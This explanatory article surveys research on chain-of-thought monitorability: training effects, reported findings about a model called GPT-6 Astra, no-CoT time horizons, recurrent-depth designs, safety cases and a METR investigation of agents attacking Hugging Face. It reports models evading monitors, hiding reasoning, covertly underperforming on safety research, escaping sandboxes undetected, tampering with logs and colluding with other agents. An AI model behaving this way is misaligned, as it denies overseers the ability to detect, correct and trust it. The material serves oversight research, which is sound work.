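| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following tasks, which require an answer that meets stated constraints, helped monitorability most in the early stage of training, and a mixture of all four kinds of data helped most over the whole run. Science data helped least, and for the 4-billion-parameter model it significantly lowered monitorability on code questions and in tests for deliberate underperformance.

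The contrast between early and late training is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The early column reports the best score in the first 300 steps, and the late column reports the change from that best score. Even if a score only fluctuated at random, its best early value would be above the starting point, and later values would show little or no further gain. The ranking of the data is harder to explain by random fluctuation, because the same method applies to every row.

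Harder training problems reduced the benefit. The smaller model reached an average g-mean² of 0.39 when trained on mathematics problems that it usually solved, but only 0.21 on problems that it got right in at most half of its attempts. The researchers suggest that rare successes gave it too little feedback to settle into consistent reasoning. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, while performance improved slightly. This result is compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning helps monitors, because they varied how long models reasoned after training.

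The gains may also be weaker evidence about the reasoning than they appear. Judging by the models' attention, the more monitorable versions drew more on the prompt and less on the chain of thought when answering. A hint test rewards attention to the prompt, because the prompt contains the hint. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. They also tested whether changing a chain's conclusion changed the answer. The results agreed well with the hint tests for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

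These gains don't contradict the evidence that training can reduce monitorability, because the two results come from different conditions. Monitorability rose in small models trained on varied or moderately difficult problems when nobody graded their reasoning, and most of the rise came in the first few hundred steps. Baker and colleagues saw concealment when they penalised the reasoning heavily, and language drifted most on tasks beyond the base model's ability. Frontier training runs are long and rely on difficult problems, so these gains are weak evidence that newer frontier models will become easier to monitor.

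*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers wasn't enough to make models depend on their reasoning, or to make that reasoning reliable enough for another reader to reach the same answer. The paper suggests that the models could solve these tasks without reasoning, in which case a better chain of thought wouldn't earn them more reward.

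Developers might instead reward good reasoning directly, but early attempts have had mixed results. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that other models can follow to an answer. When the researchers added this reward to a reward for correctness, the two seemed to cancel out, and the model learned little.

*Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its written reasoning, which the researchers measured by altering the reasoning and checking whether the model's decision changed. This training did not measurably improve faithfulness. The researchers suspect the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of text in the reasoning section, regardless of what the text said. Changing the random seed also affected the results more than changing the reward did.

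## Why are the newest models harder to monitor through their reasoning?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more work before it writes anything, so it tends to write less. It also has more control over what it does write, and can often follow instructions about what to put in its chain of thought. OpenAI's models could rarely do this in March 2026, which the company took as good news for monitoring.

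### Shorter chains, less evidence

OpenAI first tested Astra without pushing it to evade monitoring. It used the evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most chain lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| The full record | Lower at most lengths |

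Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

Most of the gap in the first row came from short chains. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, more of its chains were empty or nearly empty, and it scored lower in almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three tests, including one for cheating on coding tasks. A customer who sets the effort higher may therefore recover some of the lost evidence, but will use more tokens.

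Longer chains did not help in two other tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion. The added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains seemed unrelated to that information. Bürger and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in small models diagnosing thyroid conditions.

Astra's higher score for actions and outputs is partly a real improvement, since its final answers mentioned the planted hint more often than Sol's did on two tests. OpenAI discounts most of the other gains. In one test, the difference came mainly from two cases that had confused the monitor, and in SHADE-Arena, Astra was worse than Sol at hiding what it had done.

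The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and found that the model's reasoning was compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI expected from the API were missing. An outside monitor that depends on those summaries could have had nothing to read for most of a run.

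### Telling the model what to write

OpenAI repeated its controllability tests on Astra, comparing chains of similar length because long ones are harder to control. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. In AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

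A modest gain in control over each sentence could produce a jump of this size. Suppose a chain of 1,000 tokens has 50 sentences and the model must follow the instruction in every one. A score of 1.7% requires a success rate of about 92% per sentence, 16.1% requires 96%, and 60.9% requires 99%. AISI found that Astra's control still fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

When OpenAI instructed the models to do something covertly, Astra evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought much more often than Sol did. In some tests, telling Astra about the monitor was enough to lower detection.

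Monitors that also saw Astra's actions mostly did far better. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. The exception was sandbagging, because a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test looks the same whether the model got it wrong by mistake or on purpose. On one such test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost no sandbagging by either model. The company concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

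OpenAI also looked for hidden coding, where a model conceals its reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. It gave the models a programming task and a secret math problem that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Sol almost completely failed some problems it could solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to the full record detected it every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide long reasoning this way, and that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning.

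The evidence against hidden coding is fairly strong for mathematics, though the monitor knew it was looking for an irrelevant mathematics problem. The inference about risk is weaker, because a model can write out only the innocent part of a harmful task. In Astra's favour, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the findings on evasion came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests.

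### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

If the danger lies mainly in tasks that need no written reasoning, overseers need to know how hard those tasks can be. Researchers express this no-CoT capability as the time a person would take. Gould, Ward and colleagues, in *Think Fast*, collected more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, estimated how long each would take a person, and made models answer immediately. They then fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as:

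p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>s</sup>)

Here p is the model's success rate after a correction for guessing, t is the time a person needs to answer the question, and s sets how steeply success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon describes the difficulty of the problem, measured in human time. A model with a 30-minute horizon hasn't spent half an hour thinking, and it may not be able to plan an escape that a person could plan in that time.

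AISI published a second estimate for Astra on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) gives the report's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Some of the *Think Fast* researchers made an independent estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

| Model | Source of the estimate | Kind of question | 50% time horizon |
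|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Gould and colleagues | Broad mixture | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, September | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes |
| Best of the earlier models | AISI, December | Mathematics | About 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, September | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, December | Mathematics | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Independent estimate | Broad mixture | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

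AISI warned in September that contamination might have inflated its figure. If the problems or their solutions appeared in Astra's training data, the model could have reproduced some memorized answers instead of working them out.

The independent range is wide because the questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks that require only a short answer gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. With s = 0.276, the curve is so flat that it predicts 35% success on problems that take a person 25 hours, which is implausible for a model answering without writing out its reasoning. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, and the predicted success rate at 25 hours fell to 8%.

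That assumption is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it. With three imaginary benchmarks at 4, 8 and 16 hours, instead of ten, the median estimate is 43 minutes. Leaving out every saturated benchmark gives 9.2 minutes. The researchers think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Their interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to 62 minutes, so the horizons alone are weak evidence that Astra is better.

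Scores on the same benchmarks are stronger evidence:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers gave Astra a different prompt and one attempt per question instead of eight. They confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The benchmarks are public, so contamination is possible here too, but it would have had to affect many different kinds of task to explain this result.

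The look-up task works like the treasure hunt, and Astra followed ten links in a row without a mistake. Boppana and colleagues had found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA questions mostly genuine, but that finding may not carry over to a model that gets 89% of them right immediately, since it has much less need to reason in writing.

Filler tokens also helped Astra more than they had helped earlier models. Five hundred counting tokens raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. But on one small set of questions about strategic scheming, ten such tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

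The median forecast in *Think Fast* was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimates for Astra are roughly right, Astra reached both levels years early.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Designers can also let a model compute more before it writes by changing how information moves through it. In an ordinary Transformer, the top layer's output can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. Two research designs remove this restriction.

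In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model processes the question as usual, but the software then feeds the list of numbers from the top layer back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a word. It does this several times before the model goes back to writing words, and these steps produce no text for a monitor to read. The researchers first trained the model on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with these lists a few at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of several hundred numbers can carry far more.

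Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with recurrent depth, which repeats some of its layers before producing each token. Its first two layers turn the text into internal states. The next four process those states, then process their own output again, as many times as the user chooses. The last two produce the next token. With 32 passes through the middle four layers, information goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

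The table shows how many layers information could pass through between one written token and the next in a hypothetical 60-layer model with 10 layers at the start, 40 in the middle and 10 at the end.

| Design | Layers between written tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 60 |
| Recurrent depth, middle layers used twice | 100 |
| Recurrent depth, middle layers used ten times | 420 |
| Coconut, 50 unwritten steps | About 3,000 |

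The strongest argument for monitoring is that a model has to write down any plan with more dependent steps than its layers can complete. Each extra pass through the layers raises that limit. A Coconut model with no cap on unwritten steps would have no limit, so monitoring would depend entirely on the model's tendency to write its steps down.

In September 2026, press reports that Astra uses recurrent depth alarmed many safety researchers. Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). He added that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is much closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth.

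The effect of doubling the number of layers depends on the task. If each clue leads only to the next, doubling the layers at most doubles the number of clues the model can follow. But if the model has learned to merge neighbouring steps, as it could with the list of shuffles, doubling the rounds of merging can increase the number of steps it can handle from a thousand to a million.

Ryan Greenblatt's main worry was that a developer with a working recurrent design could keep adding passes, and that a competitor might feel forced to do the same. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had asked developers to consider how such decisions affect monitorability. Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, disagreed about whether designs that reason in internal states will become dominant. Outsiders can't count Astra's layers or passes, so they have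 to rely on OpenAI's statement that the depth is still limited.

### What caused the drop?

When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out direct training pressure on the chain of thought and changes in architecture as causes. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that better pretraining makes models much smarter without written reasoning, and that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. He also points to training tasks in which models talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, and it increasingly mixes with the private reasoning they want to leave unsupervised.

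The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains part of the decline but doubts it explains all of it. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes, well below AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes. He also notes that reinforcement learning had made earlier models worse at controlling their reasoning, whereas Korbak reported that Astra's control increased during such training. Something about the training must therefore have changed. The causes Mowshowitz suspects include recurrent depth and accidental grading of the reasoning.

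He also argues that the drop is concentrated where a model has a reason to hide something, such as destructive actions or secret side tasks. OpenAI's comparison by length partly weakens this argument, because the gap in SHADE-Arena largely disappeared for longer chains, though the gap for destructive actions did not. He also projected the expected five to nine minutes informally from a few earlier models, and contamination could account for some of the excess. Still, OpenAI's assurance about training pressure is less convincing because the company later discovered that graders had read the reasoning of some earlier models.

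OpenAI published a fuller investigation on 10 November 2026. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), including Pachocki, studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. They measured two properties that should make monitoring harder, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, and found different causes for each.

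No-CoT capability improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>) )

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Developers lower perplexity with more computation, more data and better methods. Such improvements in pretraining are much of what people mean by a jump in intelligence, so the finding largely supports Korbak's explanation.

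The findings on controllability fit the critics' view better. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, and a developer could in principle change either. The opposite effect in OpenAI's March study came from a small open model trained on mathematics. Pachocki's point about supervised communication could explain why the effect has reversed in frontier training, since a model rewarded for controlling what it tells people may apply that skill to its reasoning. A model trained on text from earlier models may also pick up their habits, as Anthropic had noted about its own models.

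The study contradicts part of each side's original position. Architecture and training affect the two properties, so capability is not the only cause, but better pretraining alone would make models need their chains of thought less. Wang, Low and colleagues do not divide Astra's decline among the four causes in their summary, so the size of each contribution remains disputed. They also call both measures imperfect. The Russian business site Inc. (Инк) reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

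Greater capability is the least welcome explanation for overseers because a developer is unlikely to stop improving pretraining. The developer can, however, fix a grader that reads the reasoning or choose not to add more passes.

### Claude, Gemini and Astra's successor

There is less evidence on other developers' models, and it often measures something else. In the March study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest controllability, at 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, but OpenAI's summary put the top of the range for frontier models at 15.4%. By either figure, some models had considerably more control than OpenAI's did at the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% at a length of 10,000 characters.

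In its December report, which covers several developers, AISI found that newer models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In a separate test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to iFeng, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

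The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The result shows a weakness in the usual fallback when a model's reasoning reveals too little, which is to watch what the model does. It doesn't show that Claude's chains of thought have become less informative, because the monitor never read them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

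iFeng reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. Newer models also often suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, and Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, monitoring could look less necessary than it is. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

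Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI had written in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it would not accept further losses in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned.

Most of these results come from tests in which researchers asked for the bad behaviour, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide things in normal use. The few unprompted cases give mixed evidence. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, according to iFeng, and METR found no sign that the agents had successfully tampered with it.

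In a later, less reassuring case, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing worse on safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their follow-up experiment, in which Astra completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when a coding task was described as capabilities research and about 10% when a matching task was described as safety research. In most of the original sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag it. An OpenAI researcher suggests that Astra found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly, and says there is no evidence of a strategy. Altering records takes a series of deliberate steps that a model will probably have to write down, but it can do a job somewhat worse than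 it could without any plan.

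## What may an overseer conclude from a reasoning trace?

An overseer can read a chain of thought or have a monitor read it. How much the result should change their mind about what the model did depends on how common misbehaviour is, how much of it the monitor catches (its recall), and how often the monitor flags an honest run by mistake. An open admission can be strong evidence even if most misbehaving models would never write one, but a clean chain of thought is reassuring only if the monitor's recall is known to be high.

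### What a flag is worth

Suppose a coding model cheats in 1% of its runs, and a monitor flags 90% of the cheating runs and 2% of the honest ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged run involved cheating:

P(cheating | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 31%

In 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 cheating runs and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 90 of its 288 flags are correct. Of the 9,712 runs it doesn't flag, 10 (about 0.1%) involve cheating.

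| Recall | False alarms | Chance of cheating after a flag | Chance of cheating after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.92% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 83% | 0.50% |

Fewer false alarms make a flag much stronger evidence of cheating, as the second and fourth rows show, but they hardly change what an overseer can conclude from a clean result. Only higher recall makes a clean result much more informative. At 10% recall, a clean result lowers the probability of cheating only from 1% to 0.92%.

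An explicit admission is an extreme case. Suppose one cheating run in ten contains a plan to return only the five answers the tests check, and one honest run in 10,000 contains such a plan, perhaps because the model considers the shortcut and rejects it. Finding the plan raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 91%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.9%.

An incriminating passage, unlike a clean chain of thought, also gives the overseer something specific to check. An ordinary flag leaves the probability of cheating at 31%, but the overseer can then run the code on a sixth date. If every cheating program fails that test and only 5% of honest ones do, a failure raises the probability to 90%.

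A monitor's recall has to be measured on the behaviour in question, because it can be much lower for a small bias than for open cheating. The monitor also misses whatever it doesn't read, so one with 90% recall that covers half of a company's traffic catches 45% of the misbehaviour.

Reading more clean traces helps only to the extent that the monitor's misses are independent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model cheats on every task of a certain kind. A monitor with 50% recall and no false alarms reads ten runs and flags none. If each miss is independent, the chance of ten in a row is about one in a thousand, and the auditor's estimate should fall from 1% to about 0.001%. But recall could also be 50% because half of such models always write about their cheating and the other half never do. Then ten clean traces leave the probability at 0.5%, the same as after one. The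 thyroid experiments were closer to the second case, because the chains almost never gave the patient's sex as a reason.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

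The agents' reasoning mattered for establishing motive, though nobody needed it to show that the attack took place. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

A model's stated motive is weak evidence by itself, but here the sequence of events supports it. Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Since they already had a way to cheat, they had little need to steal answers, but they did need to know what the scorer would accept.

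The message board offered another check on the reasoning traces, because the agents used it to coordinate and a false account of the plan would usually have got in the way. It held more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The messages are not fully independent evidence, however, because the same models wrote both the messages and the reasoning.

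At least one agent refused to join in. In a passage of its reasoning, quoted under the copy of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong, it inferred that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets. It called this malicious. The passage is more credible because the agent acted consistently with it. The passage also somewhat weakens the excuse that the other agents couldn't have known what they were part of.

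Investigators also have to establish that a record is genuine. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An agent's transcript usually includes the results of its actions as well as its reasoning, and an agent that can write to a log may be able to fake part of it. A copy that the agents could not access is therefore more trustworthy.

The investigation had other limits. To read every message, each of the three investigators would have needed to get through about eight a minute, for eight hours on each of the six days, so they presumably relied on samples or software. OpenAI controlled the records, although METR states that, except where noted, the company redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators did look beyond OpenAI's definition of the incident, which covered 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's web version gives the period in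 scope as 26 June to 13 July.

A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR has called for deeper investigations of incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine how an agent's reasoning developed during an incident, whether it tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Reading traces can help with the first three questions, but an investigator needs new experiments to find out what an agent would have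 done, and training records to answer the last question.

Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote to one another, but the monitor wasn't running and so caught none of them.

### A safety case built on two claims

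An investigator uses traces to explain harm after an incident, but a developer that wants to release a model has to argue in advance that serious harm is unlikely. The developer makes this argument in a safety case, a practice that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace to older safety-critical industries.

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz lists four kinds of argument that a developer could make.

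| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause a catastrophe |
| Control | The model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one, but reliably chooses not to |
| Deference | A trusted AI system vouches for the model |

Developers have relied mostly on showing that a model is unable to do something catastrophic, such as copying itself out of a company's servers. This is the easiest kind of claim to support, but it gets harder as models improve. Schulz proposes limiting the claim to the model without its chain of thought. The developer tests whether the model can do something catastrophic without writing down any intermediate steps. If it fails, any successful attempt requires written reasoning, and the developer then claims that a monitor would catch such reasoning.

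This argument doesn't require the chain of thought to be completely faithful. The model may pad its reasoning with irrelevant steps, or do harmless arithmetic internally, as long as it can't plan the catastrophe without the monitor noticing. Most cue tests therefore don't directly test the argument.

Both claims have to hold, so a developer that is 95% confident of inability and 90% confident of detection can be only 85% to 90% confident of both. The result also covers only one kind of harm. Schulz stresses that a full safety case needs a separate argument for every route to catastrophe that involves no monitorable reasoning.

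Tests of the inability claim can easily go wrong. They overstate what the model can do without writing if it can reason in its reply, and understate it if the developer doesn't try filler tokens or the model deliberately underperforms. The claim has also become harder to defend, because recent estimates of Astra's no-CoT time horizon are several times those for earlier models. A developer would still have to test catastrophic tasks separately, because the benchmarks behind those estimates are mostly mathematics and short puzzles.

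To support the detection claim, the developer has to test whether the model can evade the monitor when it tries to. Schulz argues that a control case fails if any prompt enables evasion, because a widely used model will read text about evading monitors, including the research papers on the subject. A trustworthiness case needs the monitor to work only during testing, when the developer can control what the model reads.

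Findings on the detection claim are mixed. Astra evades detection more often than its predecessor did when monitors read only its chain of thought, but a monitor with the full record still caught its long hidden reasoning. Other developers report smaller changes in how well their models control what they write. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 with its best-performing prompt, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro over chains of similar length.

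Sandbagging threatens both claims, because a model can look incapable by deliberately failing the capability test, or easy to monitor by deliberately failing the evasion test. OpenAI's monitors also did worst at detecting sandbagging on multiple-choice tests. Schulz wrote in October 2025 that researchers had proposed ways to prevent sandbagging but had not yet validated them.

In a September 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki asks researchers to build up safety cases step by step for more capable models. He also wants companies' voluntary frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He doesn't specify what evidence would meet such a bar. Under Schulz's scheme, an auditor would need at least the results from testing the model for dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought,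 and from attempts to evade the monitor. Pachocki adds that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### An opportunity, a weakening tool or no explanation at all

Researchers disagree about how much an overseer should rely on written reasoning, partly because they have different uses in mind. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and recommended it as one more layer of defence. They warned that when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a chain of thought that looks harmless is not strong evidence of safety. They also asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding how to train and release a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But they thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of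 monitorability in exchange for a dramatic gain in alignment.

Pachocki, who signed that paper, wrote 14 months later that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He still calls monitoring critical for studying Astra. In his account, it was meant only to let OpenAI watch the abilities a model gains from reasoning in text, not to reveal every bad tendency. He hopes to combine it with monitors that read a model's internal states, and expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general.

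Barez and colleagues went further in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). According to Schulz, they reviewed the evidence and concluded that nobody can take a chain of thought as ground truth about what is happening in a model. The cue tests and the experiments on internal states support this conclusion. But a chain of thought can still warn of a problem without explaining its cause. Their conclusion is therefore a strong objection to telling a job applicant that a model rejected her for the reasons it wrote, but a much weaker objection to stopping a run in which the model writes that it will fake the test results.

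An overseer can also misjudge reasoning that is fully visible. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. On analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the jury's exact accuracy was 42%, lower than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across three of the graded models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

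In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but the overflow couldn't happen because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material (κ = 0.56), which suggests that the task was hard but feasible.

Li and colleagues therefore want separate evidence for faithfulness and for monitorability. This is compatible with the other positions. Korbak and colleagues can be right to rely on the monitor's success even if Barez and colleagues are right that the same model's text is not a reliable account of its computation.

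A persuasive chain of thought can make a monitor worse at detecting harm. Davies and Bearman cite an Anthropic assessment of recent security incidents as evidence that a model's reasoning may convince a monitor that harmful activity is allowed. Pachocki also describes models that learn to turn thoughts that seem aligned into justifications for reaching the goal. When a model writes that an attack must be part of a simulation, an overseer learns what the model wrote before attacking, but should not conclude from it that the attack was harmless.

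### What a summary costs an outside reviewer

Most customers of the leading closed models can't read the raw trace. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that the choice between showing the raw trace and showing only a sanitised summary determines whether outside auditors can understand a model after its release.

Li and colleagues say that a summary may leave out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reviewer needs to judge the model's confidence. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the raw trace doesn't support. They didn't measure how often this happens, because their experiments used open models with raw traces.

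Summarising the chain of thought can greatly reduce a monitor's recall. Suppose a monitor that reads only the chain of thought catches 90% of cheating in raw traces. If summaries keep the revealing remark only half the time, recall falls to 45%, and the chance of cheating when the monitor raises no flag rises from 0.10% to 0.56%. If 80% of the summaries are missing, as in the worst case in AISI's tests of Astra, recall falls to 18% even if every remaining summary is perfect. An incriminating summary is still useful, but a reviewer can't tell whether the model or the summariser wrote the incriminating words.

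To make such gaps visible, Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to each claim about oversight. The statement names the property in question and the text that the reviewer saw, and labels each step of the inference as supported, unsupported or assumed. A reviewer who finds no cheating in a customer's summaries might write:

| Step in the inference | Status |
|---|---|
| The model writes about cheating when it cheats | Supported, by tests on similar tasks |
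| The summary keeps what it wrote | Assumed |
| The monitor recognises it | Supported, but only for raw traces |

The conclusion holds only if the summaries are complete. The developer could test this by running the same monitor on the raw traces and the summaries of the same runs.

### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators. They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each on qualities such as how informative it is and whether an outsider could verify it. In October 2026 they compared their proposals with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published.

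| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Result for all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests that cover different failures | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
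| Uplift | How much the chain of thought improves monitoring over actions alone | Full |

In March 2026, OpenAI became the first company to report uplift with a new model. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning in SHADE-Arena and publishes scores for unfaithful thinking. Google DeepMind reports legibility, detection and uplift for Argon. Each company uses its own tasks and measures, so readers can't compare the scores directly. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all the indicators is feasible because at least one company has reported each of them. By their own assessment, though, uplift is the only indicator that any company reports in full.

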